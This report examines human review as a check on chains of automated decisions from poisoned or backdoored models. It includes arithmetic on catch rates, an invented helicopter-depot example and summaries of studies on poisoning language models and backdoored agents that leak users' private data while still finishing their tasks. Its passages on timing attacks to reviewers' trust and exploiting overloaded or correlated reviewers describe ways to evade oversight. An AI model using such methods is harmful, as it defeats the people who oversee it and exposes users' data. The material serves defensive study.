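# Human review as a safeguard against chains of automated decisions from a compromised AI model

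## What a compromised model is and where people can intervene

A compromised model is an AI model whose behaviour an outsider has altered by tampering with its training data, its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its outputs), its supply chain or its inputs. A corrupted decision is a single output or action that is wrong because of the tampering. Many organisations connect models to other software so that one program acts on another's output without a person checking it first. A cascade is a series of such automated decisions, and an error near its start can spread far before anyone notices.

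One proposed safeguard is human review, in which people check a model's output before it is acted on or another machine learns from it. Part of its appeal is that technical defences come without guarantees. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that nobody has security proofs for widely used learning algorithms, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

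### How an outsider compromises a model

A model has a training stage, in which an algorithm fits the weights to examples, and a deployment stage, in which the finished model handles new cases. Attackers can act at either stage.

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy overall, and developers who monitor standard performance figures will usually see it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases and can leave the overall score almost unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A small share of bad examples can be enough, and the attacker may not have to break into anything. Attackers might instead alter the public data on which developers build, as Mohr (2024) points out in *Zero-Day Delivery*, a legal study of hacking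 risks in military logistics.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later experimenters used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Mohr imagines a military version in which an order from US European Command for 10,000 gallons of fuel causes a logistics model to halve the ammunition going to Indo-Pacific Command.

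An attacker who can reach the model can change its weights directly, without tampering with the data, or hide malicious code in a supplier's component. Few organisations build everything themselves. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models, so one tainted model can end up in many systems.

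An attacker can change a deployed model's output without altering the model itself, by manipulating its inputs in ways that people overlook or dismiss. The standard example is a few pieces of tape on a stop sign. In Mohr's logistics example, a data entry looks to a person exactly like an order for 10,000 gallons of fuel, but the model processes it as an order for 10,000 short-range missiles.

Most of these examples are experimental or hypothetical. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and they list only a handful of documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal scanning service so that its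 classifier would mislabel the family. In all three cases, adversaries targeted a model that kept updating on outside material.

### How an attack differs from an ordinary error

If new cases resemble the test cases, a model's error rate in testing is a fair guide to its error rate in use, and a manager can plan around it. But the test set does not contain a backdoor's trigger, so a good score is no evidence of how the model will behave when the trigger appears, and the attacker chooses when that happens. Hershkovitz describes "dormant" poisoning that stays inactive until a crisis. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on military software that recommends targets and courses of action, warns of tampered models that behave normally in testing and act against their operators under set conditions. It cites research suggesting that such behaviour can survive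 standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it.

The attacker can also make the error look plausible. Hershkovitz argues that in logistics and maintenance, a poisoned forecast that misallocates supplies would pass for "natural drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. He does not tie this general argument to a known attack on a logistics system, but it has some technical support. The NIST taxonomy includes the result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

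Attackers can choose to make a model's errors plausible, but some attacks produce absurd ones. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that a manipulated image can lead a classifier to label a turtle as a rifle, a mistake that no ordinary deception would cause an intelligence officer to make. Anyone who sees the image will catch the error, so much depends on whether the reviewer is shown the image or only the classifier's label.

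### An invented example

Suppose a depot overhauls helicopters. Mechanics remove the bearings, photograph them and enter their batch codes, and a model classifies each bearing as serviceable or worn. Someone at the firm that supplied the training data has planted a backdoor that makes the model classify a worn bearing as serviceable when its record contains a certain batch code. No bearing in the depot's acceptance tests had that code, and the model passed.

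In the month when the code first appears, the model classifies 40 bearings correctly except for six worn ones, which it marks as fit for use. The stock system, a separate program, counts the six as usable, leaves replacements off its next order and spends the money on rotor parts. The maintenance scheduler, another separate program, calculates from the same records that bearings are lasting longer than last year and extends the interval between inspections from 200 flying hours to 250. Helicopters now fly for longer on worn bearings, and there are too few spares in stock.

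Nobody has tampered with the stock system or the scheduler. Both work as intended, and an engineer who tested either one would find no fault.

### Where a person can step in

People can first intervene before training, by inspecting the examples and tracing where they came from. Hershkovitz considers this the most effective point to keep poisoned data out. An inspector at the supplier could compare the labels on a sample of photographs with the actual bearings, which would expose a false label if the sample included one. This check would not expose clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the examples but does not control the labels, because the labels can all be correct.

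People can make the same kind of check when one machine trains another. This report calls that human-aided machine-to-machine learning, a phrase with no settled definition, which here means any training in which one machine's outputs teach another and people check, label or correct what passes between them. An example would be people checking the depot's classifications before they are used to train a wear-forecasting model at a second depot. Similar methods exist under other names. *ECCV Caption* (2022), a paper on matching images with captions, describes annotation in which machines propose labels and people verify them, and a version in which people and machines take turns over several rounds, correcting and learning from each other's labels. In *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* (2020), a model sorted disaster photographs into three levels of damage, and human experts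 reviewed a sample, either agreeing with the model's label or supplying a new one, which the developers hoped to use in retraining. Both projects dealt with accidental errors. Checking a sample is a sensible way to find those, but it can easily miss a rare trigger.

The next opportunity to intervene comes before a decision takes effect, when a human in the loop must approve it. Mohr expects military logistics systems to work this way, since they are unlikely to move people or supplies without an operator's confirmation. The approver's position in the cascade affects what they can catch. Someone who approves the classifications can inspect the bearing itself. Someone who approves the stock order sees a reasonable-looking request for rotor parts. The six missing bearings are not on the order, so the approver has nothing to reject. Someone who approves the new schedule sees a figure of 250 hours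 and a wear chart that supports it.

A signature also guarantees little by itself. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, defines meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the system's output. The person who approves the schedule has the authority to override it but, without the bearings, has hardly any basis for doing so.

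During operation, a human is usually on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, people can intervene only by switching the whole system off. A supervisor at the depot might notice that the recorded wear rate has dropped oddly fast. To intervene, a person needs a visible signal and enough time between the signal and the harm. Where time is short, designers can add an automatic stop, a preset limit that halts a system without waiting for a person. A rule that no inspection interval may grow by more than a tenth in a year would have blocked the jump to 250 hours, regardless of what anyone believed about the bearings.

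People can investigate after a failure. For example, when a bearing fails, engineers may strip the gearbox and notice that the bad parts share a batch code. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the malicious training samples, and Hershkovitz thinks retraining from verified clean data is the most reliable repair. Review at this stage is too late to undo the first failure, but it can prevent the next. Its weakness is the evidence it relies on. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, the first part of Annett and Giordano's essay, observes that military staffs may see the effects of a decision only through the data systems that informed it. Similarly, an auditor who checks the depot's classifier against the depot's own records will find the six bearings listed as serviceable.

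### The claim that people will recognise an attack

Alhajjar (2022), a mathematician at the US Military Academy, argues for human review in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre. He discusses attacks that cause military systems to misidentify vehicles, bombs and aircraft, and concludes that "keeping humans in or on the loop is essential in such situations" because "people can recognize an adversarial attack and guide the system to appropriate behaviours."

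Alhajjar cites Danks, who had made the same recommendation two years earlier in nearly the same words, except that Danks wrote that people can "(hopefully!)" recognise the attack. Danks expected it to work because the manipulations that fool image classifiers rarely fool people, who can tell a turtle from a rifle and still obey a stop sign with tape on it. He limited the advice to applications in which a person can be directly involved, which often excludes intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems. These systems take in more data than people could ever look through, and some process images on the sensor and may not keep the original for a reviewer to check. Even when the evidence is available, there may be no time to examine it. For such systems, he warned, "there may not always be a human to intercept adversarial attacks". In his most extreme example, a person may keep the decision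 to launch nuclear weapons but still rely on analysis that nobody checked to understand what is happening in the world.

Alhajjar's essay does not mention this limit. Neither writer measures how often people recognise an attack, and their shared reasoning applies much better to manipulated images than to poisoned forecasts. People are very good at recognising a turtle in an image, but not nearly as good at noticing that a forecast of 250 flying hours should have been 200.

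Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The depot's inspector makes an error of commission by signing off a visibly pitted bearing because the screen reads "serviceable", and an error of omission by never picking the bearing up because no warning appeared. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect over-trust to be worst when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the work moves fast. Anyone who reviews the end of a cascade is in roughly that position.

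### What would count as evidence

Testing Alhajjar's claim requires at least two numbers. The catch rate is the share of corrupted or wrong decisions that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer rejects. If the depot's inspector stops three of the six bad classifications and two of the 34 good ones, the catch rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is about 6%. Both numbers are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would bring the depot to a halt.

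Theory can show how much damage reviewers would prevent by catching a given share of errors at a given point in a cascade, but not what share they actually catch. Controlled experiments can measure that share because the experimenters plant the errors and know how many there were, but the participants may not be professionals and have little at stake. Observation of deployed systems shows how working reviewers perform under ordinary pressure, though there is usually no complete list of the errors they missed. Case records, such as accident investigations, cover whole cascades with real consequences, but they over-represent failures because an inquiry seldom follows when a reviewer stops a bad order.

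It also matters whether each piece of evidence concerns accidents or attacks. Most of what researchers know about human reviewers concerns accidents, while the safeguard is meant for attacks, which could be harder or easier to catch. An attacker who imitates ordinary model drift should be harder to catch than an obvious malfunction. One who makes a model classify a turtle as a rifle may be easier to catch, provided that someone looks at the turtle itself.

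## How much a human check can stop in theory

Simple arithmetic shows how much a reviewer with a given catch rate can prevent. The examples below use illustrative numbers, chosen to keep the sums easy.

### What gets past the reviewers

Suppose a system makes n decisions an hour and a share q of them is corrupted. People review a share r of all decisions, picked at random, and their catch rate is d. They stop a corrupted decision only if they both review it and recognise it, which happens with probability rd. The number of corrupted decisions that take effect each hour is therefore

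nq(1 − rd).

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions an hour (n), 1% of them are corrupted (q), and reviewers catch 70% of the corrupted decisions they see (d). If people review everything, they stop 70 of the 100 corrupted decisions each hour and miss 30. At 30 seconds per decision, this takes 300,000 seconds of work every hour, or about 83 reviewers working without a break. Reviewing a random 5% of decisions takes only about four reviewers, but 96.5 corrupted decisions get through on average. More accurate reviewers would hardly help, because even if they caught every corrupted decision in the 5% sample, 95 would still get through.

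*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical study of patent offices, courts and peer review, uses the same formula for full review and adds the condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and the catch rate falls. The paper cites evidence that when a promotion reduces a patent examiner's hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

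In the example, a manager with 50 reviewers instead of 83 could have them review 60% of decisions properly, and 58 corrupted decisions would pass. Or the reviewers could spend 18 seconds on every decision, which is better only if they still catch more than 42% of the corrupted ones. Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling review capacity postpones it by 2.6 years when the load grows by 30% a year. He has not calibrated his model on real institutions, and he assumes that anyone can submit work, which is not true of a depot that controls its own volume. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also advise organisations that connect many AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act in several steps) to plan for, among other failures, oversight that becomes overloaded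 before people can intervene.

Overload is also hard for managers to detect, because they can count only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the model makes 100 corrupted decisions an hour and tired reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 35%. Managers then see 35 rejections an hour instead of 70, so the model appears to have improved, even though the number of corrupted decisions that pass has risen from 30 to 65.

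### One catch as an alarm

Reviewing a 5% sample stops few corrupted decisions but can alert reviewers to the problem. Each corrupted decision has a 3.5% chance of being sampled and recognised. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.965 to the power of 100, or about 3%, so reviewers have about a 97% chance of catching at least one within the hour.

Catching a bad decision prevents only that one error unless someone then stops the system. If four reviewers can stop the system at the first catch, they do so after 17 minutes on average, when about 28 corrupted decisions have passed. If 83 reviewers check every decision but can only reject them one at a time, 30 corrupted decisions pass in the first hour and another 30 in every hour after that.

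False alarms make such a rule hard to follow. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of sound decisions, the sample produces about ten false rejections an hour alongside 3.5 correct ones. A system that halted at every rejection would stop every four or five minutes, and about three in four of those halts would be false alarms. A sensible manager would wait for a pattern, such as several rejections with the same batch code, and more corrupted decisions would pass in the meantime.

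The alarm is also weak against an attacker who needs only a few errors. A 5% sample with a 70% catch rate would find at least one of the depot's six misclassified bearings only 19% of the time. An hour with no errors caught doesn't prove much either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) shows formally that the upper bound on risk stays above zero after a test with no observed errors. In the example here, if reviewers check 500 decisions in an hour and catch nothing, about 85 of the 10,000 decisions could still be corrupted, at the usual 95% confidence level.

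What happens when the system stops also matters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market in which 400 AI agents trade one stock. An automatic stop that sold an agent's shares at a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 price shocks into price falls of more than half, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own loss limits. The paper recommends halting the agent and leaving its position unchanged.

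### When one error leads to others

So far each corrupted decision has done its harm alone. To model a cascade, suppose that each corrupted decision that takes effect triggers m more on average, and that each of these must pass a check before it takes effect. The average number that get through at each step is

R = m(1 − rd).

If R is below 1, each step has fewer decisions on average than the last, and the expected total, counting the first decision, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no bound. This model is called a branching process. Engineers also use it for blackouts, where one failed line overloads others, and epidemiologists use it for the early spread of a disease.

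With m = 1.5 and people reviewing everything, small differences in the catch rate have large effects:

| Catch rate | R | Expected total | Expected total within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 1.05 | no bound | 14 |
| No review | 1.50 | no bound | 171 |

"No bound" means that the cascade would grow forever if it never stopped, but most real cascades run out of steps. The last column shows that over ten steps, reviewers who catch 30% are about half as good as those who catch 40%, and both are far better than no reviewers.

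Full review keeps R below 1 only if the catch rate exceeds 1 − 1/m. That threshold is about 33% when m is 1.5, but 75% when m is 4, which is more than the 70% reviewer catches. Spot checks by the same reviewer have less effect than full review, and checking 5% of decisions lowers R only from 1.5 to 1.45.

Models that teach other models are a worry because one false label can lead to many wrong decisions. If a false label leads a second model to make 1,000 wrong decisions, m is 1,000 and reviewers would have to catch more than 99.9% of false labels to hold R below 1. In practice, a poisoning attack works only if enough bad examples get through to teach the behaviour. Removing 70 of 100 poisoned examples may therefore prevent the whole attack or hardly weaken it, depending on how many the attacker needed.

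Several recent models apply the same reasoning to AI agents that read each other's messages. In the model that Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Spark to Fire*, an error initially spreads if the chance that an agent adopts it from a neighbour, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it again (the correction rate). To test this, they planted a false claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions in each of six software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, including in set-ups where some agents had the role of reviewer. The correction rate that best fitted their data was between zero and 2.5% per round. The reviewers were AI agents, so the experiment did not directly test human review, but it shows that adding a review role does not necessarily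 push R below 1.

Xie and colleagues also found that an error's spread depends on where it starts. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, an error planted in the supervising agent reached all the other agents, while an error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them. Errors became harder to correct as contaminated work built up, from one round by the second step to almost four by the sixth. These results favour putting scarce reviewers early in a cascade and at the points that handle the most messages.

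Checking each part of a system separately can make the whole look safer than it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two classes of agents. A compromised agent of the first class compromises on average 0.75 others of its own class and 0.40 of the second. One of the second class compromises 0.55 of the first and 0.45 of its own. Within either class alone the compromise would die out, but because each class also compromises the other, it grows by a factor of 1.092 per step. If people checked every route between agents equally well, stopping a little over 8% of transfers would bring this factor below 1. If they caught 70% of the compromised transfers they reviewed, they would need to review about 12% of all transfers. A small amount of review can therefore be enough when the growth factor starts just above 1.

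The threshold is also less sharp than the formula suggests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a sudden change at R = 1, but for a randomly connected fleet of agents whose size grows without limit. Even in that case, its formula gives a large outbreak that reaches only about 9% of the fleet at R = 1.05 and 58% at R = 1.5. The change is more gradual in small networks. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reports simulations of 32 agents and counts an outbreak when the error reaches at least seven of them. This happened in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64 and in 19.6% at R = 1.20.

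People can also clean up afterwards instead of checking beforehand. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread by themselves between agents, projects that the attack would stay far above the threshold for sustained spread even if occasional manual oversight cleared 5% of compromised agents in each round of interaction. The 5% is an assumption, but clean-up would have to be much faster to matter at the transmission rates the paper uses.

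### Errors that reviewers miss together

The branching model overestimates what review can stop because it treats every check as an independent chance to notice the error. A 70% catch rate could mean that a reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each corrupted decision, or that the reviewer always recognises 70% of the ways a model can go wrong and never recognises the other 30%. The difference is large in a cascade that spreads copies of one error, because in the second case a reviewer who misses one copy will miss them all.

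With m = 1.5 and full review again, the expected total is 1.8 decisions if reviewers have an independent chance of catching each copy. If they instead catch either every copy or none, there is a 70% chance that they stop the chain at its first link and a 30% chance that it runs unchecked. Over ten steps, the expected total is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 171, or about 52 decisions. This is almost 30 times as many as with independent chances, although the average catch rate is 70% in both cases.

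Extra reviewers lose much of their value for the same reason. Three people with independent 30% chances of missing an error would all miss it 2.7% of the time, but if they look at the same misleading screen, they could all miss it 30% of the time. Sampling also becomes a less reliable alarm. If reviewers either always recognise a flaw or never do, the chance of at least one catch in the 5% sample drops from 97% to about 70%, and a second hour of sampling adds almost nothing. An attacker therefore has a strong incentive to look for the 30% of errors that reviewers miss.

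Although shared errors are harder to discover, they are easier to clear up. Once someone recognises one copy, they can search the records for others with the same batch code.

It is an open question how much correlation matters in practice. The branching model has a respectable record even though it assumes independence. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) calls that assumption "surprisingly successful" and cites validations against real power-line failures, all of which tested predictions of the total number of lines lost. But those failures were not copies of one error, and no human review took place between them.

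In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in systems of cooperating AI agents that answered questions. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all the agents that read the shared input received it. The agents could often correct another agent's mistake, but not one they all shared.

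Variety among agents helps up to a point. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 200 agents with the same instructions and underlying model crashed the price in 93% of runs after one headline. Giving them five different investor personalities reduced this to 4%. With 400 agents, the price crashed in every run, with or without the different personalities. Because shared causes of failure shift the threshold, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats R as a value to estimate separately for each deployment. An estimate of R based on a catch rate measured on unrelated errors could be badly wrong.

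### When a check pays for itself

Reviewers cost money and time, and they sometimes block good decisions. Let L be the loss from a corrupted decision, c the cost of one review in labour and delay, f the false-alarm rate and B the cost of blocking a sound decision. Reviewing a decision pays when

qdL > c + (1 − q)fB.

The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to prevent. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of a false alarm.

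Suppose the depot's stock system orders small parts, and a wrong order costs $20 to fix. A 30-second review at $30 an hour costs 25 cents. If 1% of orders are wrong (q) and reviewers catch 70% of those (d), each review prevents an expected loss of 14 cents. If reviewers also wrongly block 2% of sound orders, at $2 each, false alarms add about 4 cents to the cost of a review. The depot would then spend 29 cents per order to save 14, and at 10,000 orders an hour, checking them all would lose it about $1,500 an hour.

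Suppose the decision is whether to extend the interval between helicopter inspections, and a wrong decision costs $500,000. An engineer's review costs $100, including the delay, and in 5% of sound cases it leads to an unnecessary inspection that costs $1,000. The review prevents an expected loss of $3,500 and costs about $150 on average. It would still pay for itself if only one such decision in 2,300 were corrupted.

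Organisations usually keep human checks for rare, costly or irreversible actions, and the condition explains why. If an action is rare, the depot can afford slow reviews with a high catch rate because it pays for few of them. A costly action raises L. If people can reverse an action cheaply, L is only the cost of reversing it, but if the action is irreversible, L is the full loss.

The weakness of this reasoning is that nobody knows q for an attack. If one parts order in a million is corrupted, a check pays only when a wrong order costs more than $400,000, so a manager who considers only attacks may conclude that no check is worth having. But ordinary errors also count towards q, and a check that pays for itself by catching them will catch some attacks at no extra cost, though perhaps a much smaller share of attacks than of errors.

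Simpler versions of the condition are common. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) presents the standard cost-loss rule, which calls for review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. If a review costs 20% of the loss, a 30% chance of a fault justifies it. The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every fault and never raises a false alarm. Lonkar is more careful, and asks organisations to record how often reviewers accept a machine's error and how often they change a correct answer.

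Cascades raise the value of an early check. If each wrong parts order leads to nine more, catching the first one saves $200 instead of $20. The expected saving rises from 14 cents to $1.40, so a check that would have lost money now saves more than it costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. When that harm starts at a third of the cost of a review, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When it starts at 80% of the cost, the best policy leaves 8% unreviewed, and when it starts above the cost, none. These figures are a conceptual illustration, not estimates from data. They also depend on treating a reviewed action as safe, which favours review.

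Delay makes c hard to estimate, because one slow check holds up everything behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who review AI drafts while other work waits. In that model, congestion raises the error probability at which a review is worth the time, so busy reviewers should rationally let more drafts through unchecked. This helps an attacker whose backdoor stays dormant until a crisis, when the queue is longest and skipping a review is easiest to justify.

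Reviewers may also weigh the time a check takes against the time they expect to lose by skipping it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model reviewed AI drafts with an error rate that the experimenters set and disclosed. At a 2% error rate, three in four reviews checked nothing. At 5%, a full check took 27 minutes, the expected loss from skipping it was 30 minutes, and 54% of reviews covered every line. The test does not show that people behave this way. If they do, a low rate of corruption protects the attacker both because there is less to find and because reviewers are less likely to look.

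### Attacks timed to the reviewer's trust

The models above hold the catch rate fixed, but people tend to check a system less after seeing it work well, and an attacker could wait for that. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) simulates such attacks on a person who makes ten decisions in a row with the help of an AI model. The AI model is right 80% of the time and the person 90%, and their errors are independent.

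A trust score, which starts at 0.8, determines whether the model's answer or the person's is used. While the score is at least 0.7, the person adopts the model's answer without forming their own. Below 0.7, the person decides. After each task, the new score is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the old score and 20% on how the latest task went. The attacker knows all of this and chooses which tasks to attack. An attack changes the model's answer but doesn't affect the person's own judgment.

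Two attacks did the most damage. Further attacks added nothing or even reduced the damage, because the person stopped trusting the model and took over. Two attacks were most damaging when they came on the first and last tasks, with a run of correct answers in between to rebuild trust, and least damaging when they came in a row.

Fan and colleagues also derive formulas for a simplified case. With the accuracies from the simulation, and if a successful attack always produces a wrong decision, they give the following results:

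| Tasks attacked, out of ten | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| First | 1.9 |
| Last | 2.8 |
| First and second | 1.9 |
| Ninth and tenth | 2.7 |
| First and last, with trust back from the third task | 3.5 |

An early attack leaves the person slightly better off than no attack, because they stop trusting the model and decide for themselves. This result follows from the assumption that people are right 90% of the time and the model 80%. If the model were more accurate than its reviewer, as many now are on narrow tasks, losing trust would add errors.

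The derivation and the simulation are not fully consistent. The formulas assume that trust depends mostly on the latest task, so one attack is enough to break it, while the simulation gives 80% of the weight to the past. To compare pairs of attacks, Fan and colleagues score an attacked task at 0.3 and a clean one at 0.7. If nothing else affects trust, an attack on the first task lowers the trust score from 0.8 to 0.7, which is the threshold. Two attacks in a row lower it to 0.62, and clean tasks can then raise it toward 0.7 but never back to it. The contrast between spaced and consecutive attacks may therefore depend largely on where the threshold is set. When they varied the settings, attacks did more damage with a lower threshold and less with a more accurate person.

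No people took part in the simulation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules leave out how trust varies between individuals and tasks, and that they model one person where many organisations have teams. The simulation makes it plausible that a patient attacker could do more harm than a persistent one. It cannot show how often a person would recognise a corrupted decision, because it assumes that anyone who decides independently is immune to the attack.

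## Experiments on people checking what one machine teaches another

The simulation by Fan and colleagues assumed that people who judge for themselves are immune to an attack. Experiments on training data suggest that this is roughly true for some attacks but badly wrong for others. People notice most false labels, but they miss most poisoned images that carry a correct label, and some faults leave nothing in the data for a person to notice. In all of these experiments, researchers planted the fault themselves, usually to imitate an attacker.

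### How a fault passes between machines

Developers often have a large model, the teacher, write examples and then train a cheaper model, the student, on them. A person can read each example and judge whether it is accurate and harmless. But the student also learns from patterns spread over thousands of examples, and a person reading them one at a time is unlikely to see those patterns.

Sometimes the teacher supplies only the labels. For example, if a second depot trains its model on the helicopter depot's classifications, the student model learns any false labels among them. An inspector can check each label against the photograph or, better, against the bearing itself.

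AI agents can learn from recordings of what other agents saw and did at each step of a task. A person can check whether each recorded action served the task. This is slower than checking a label and takes more knowledge, because an action such as sending a customer's address to an outside server may be correct in one task and a leak in another.

A developer can also start from weights that someone else trained, or several organisations can train copies of one model and pool the changes to the weights. A person who opens the weight files finds only long lists of numbers, so the practical check is to test how the model behaves before and after each change.

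### What professional labellers caught

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies to test whether people can serve as the last defence against data poisoning. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The researchers made 16 sets of 1,000 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. One attack changed only the labels, ten changed both the label and the image, and five changed only the image. In an image-only attack, a picture of a frog keeps the label "frog" but is slightly altered in ways that affect what a model learns.

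Three people inspected each set, and each person saw only one set. A web page showed them every image with its label, and they decided whether the image was clean and matched the label. The table gives their average catch rates and what those rates would mean if someone deleted every flagged image.

| What the attacker changed | Catch rate | Poisoned share before | Poisoned share after |
|---|---|---|---|
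| Labels only | 91.67% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Labels and images | 89.2% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Images only | under 14% | 10% | over 9.5% |

The inspectors also flagged an average of 9.13% of the clean images across all the attacks, or about 82 of the 900 clean images in a set. The rate for any one attack may differ. For an image-only attack, an inspector would flag at most 14 poisoned images and about 82 clean ones, so roughly six in seven flags would be wrong. Flagging 96 images at random would catch about ten poisoned ones. Inspection of this kind takes a day's work, removes about 82 good images, and leaves the data almost as poisoned as before.

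The results for changed labels are much better, but whether they are good enough depends on how the data is used next. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether people could pick out a small clean set for automated defences to use as a reference. Those defences were very sensitive to mistakes in the set. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 reference images were all clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned. In a test on road signs, a method for removing backdoors cut the attack's success rate to 13% when its 1,000 reference images were clean, but the rate was 82% when eight of them were poisoned. The labellers would have left about ten to thirteen poisoned images in every 1,000, enough that the defences could fail when using the set they picked.

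People still beat the existing automated methods by a wide margin when labels had changed, but they did worse than most of those methods on image-only attacks. Zeng and colleagues then proposed software that searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. They report that it picked out sets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks.

The experiment used only one collection of tiny images, and Zeng and colleagues left the effect of higher resolution to later work. Larger photographs might make alterations easier to see, but they also give an attacker more room to hide them. The label-only figure comes from one attack and three inspectors. The test was also probably easier than real work. The inspectors had been told to look for bad images, and one image in ten was bad, whereas a real inspector may look through thousands of sound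 ones without knowing about an attack. Almost anyone can also tell a frog from a lorry, but judging whether a bearing is worn takes training.

### A few bad documents among millions

The labellers looked at every image in their sets, but no team could read all the text a large language model first trains on. The number of bad documents an attacker needs therefore matters a great deal. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

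In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how many planted documents it takes to compromise one. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 compromised models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

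Anyone who opened one of the poisoned documents would have noticed the gibberish at once, but a reviewer would be unlikely to come across one. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer would need to read about 430,000 random documents for an even chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 3,600 hours, or two years of full-time work. Software can search for gibberish much faster, but a subtler backdoor would be harder to detect this way.

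Partial review can still help, because a poisoning attack fails when too few bad examples get through. Here, 100 documents were too few, so if filters and reviewers removed 70% of 250, the remaining 75 would probably have no effect. An attacker who expected this could plant 1,000 and have 300 left, though the extra documents would give reviewers more chances to find one.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. A given number of poisoned examples worked almost as well among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. People have the best chance of reading a useful share of the data during fine-tuning.

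The study tested only simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, according to Anthropic, the AI company that carried it out with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the first stage survives the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

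### Agents that do their job and leak data

When people cannot read all the training data, checking a model for poor work may not reveal that it is compromised, as Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Malice in Agentland*. They trained agents on recordings of customer service with software tools and of website navigation. Some recordings taught the agent to send the user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

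In the customer-service tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, and 80 caused leaks in 1% of tests. With 100 poisoned examples (2.5% of the training set), the agents leaked data in 97% of tests. They completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, since leaking data did not stop them from finishing. Further training that rewarded completed tasks improved their performance by about ten percentage points but left the backdoor intact.

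A manager who tracked only completed tasks would have had no reason to suspect these agents. Whether an attack stays hidden in this way depends on the attacker's aim, though. When the researchers taught a web agent to go to a different website instead of leaking data, it completed only 5% of its tasks, which any manager would notice.

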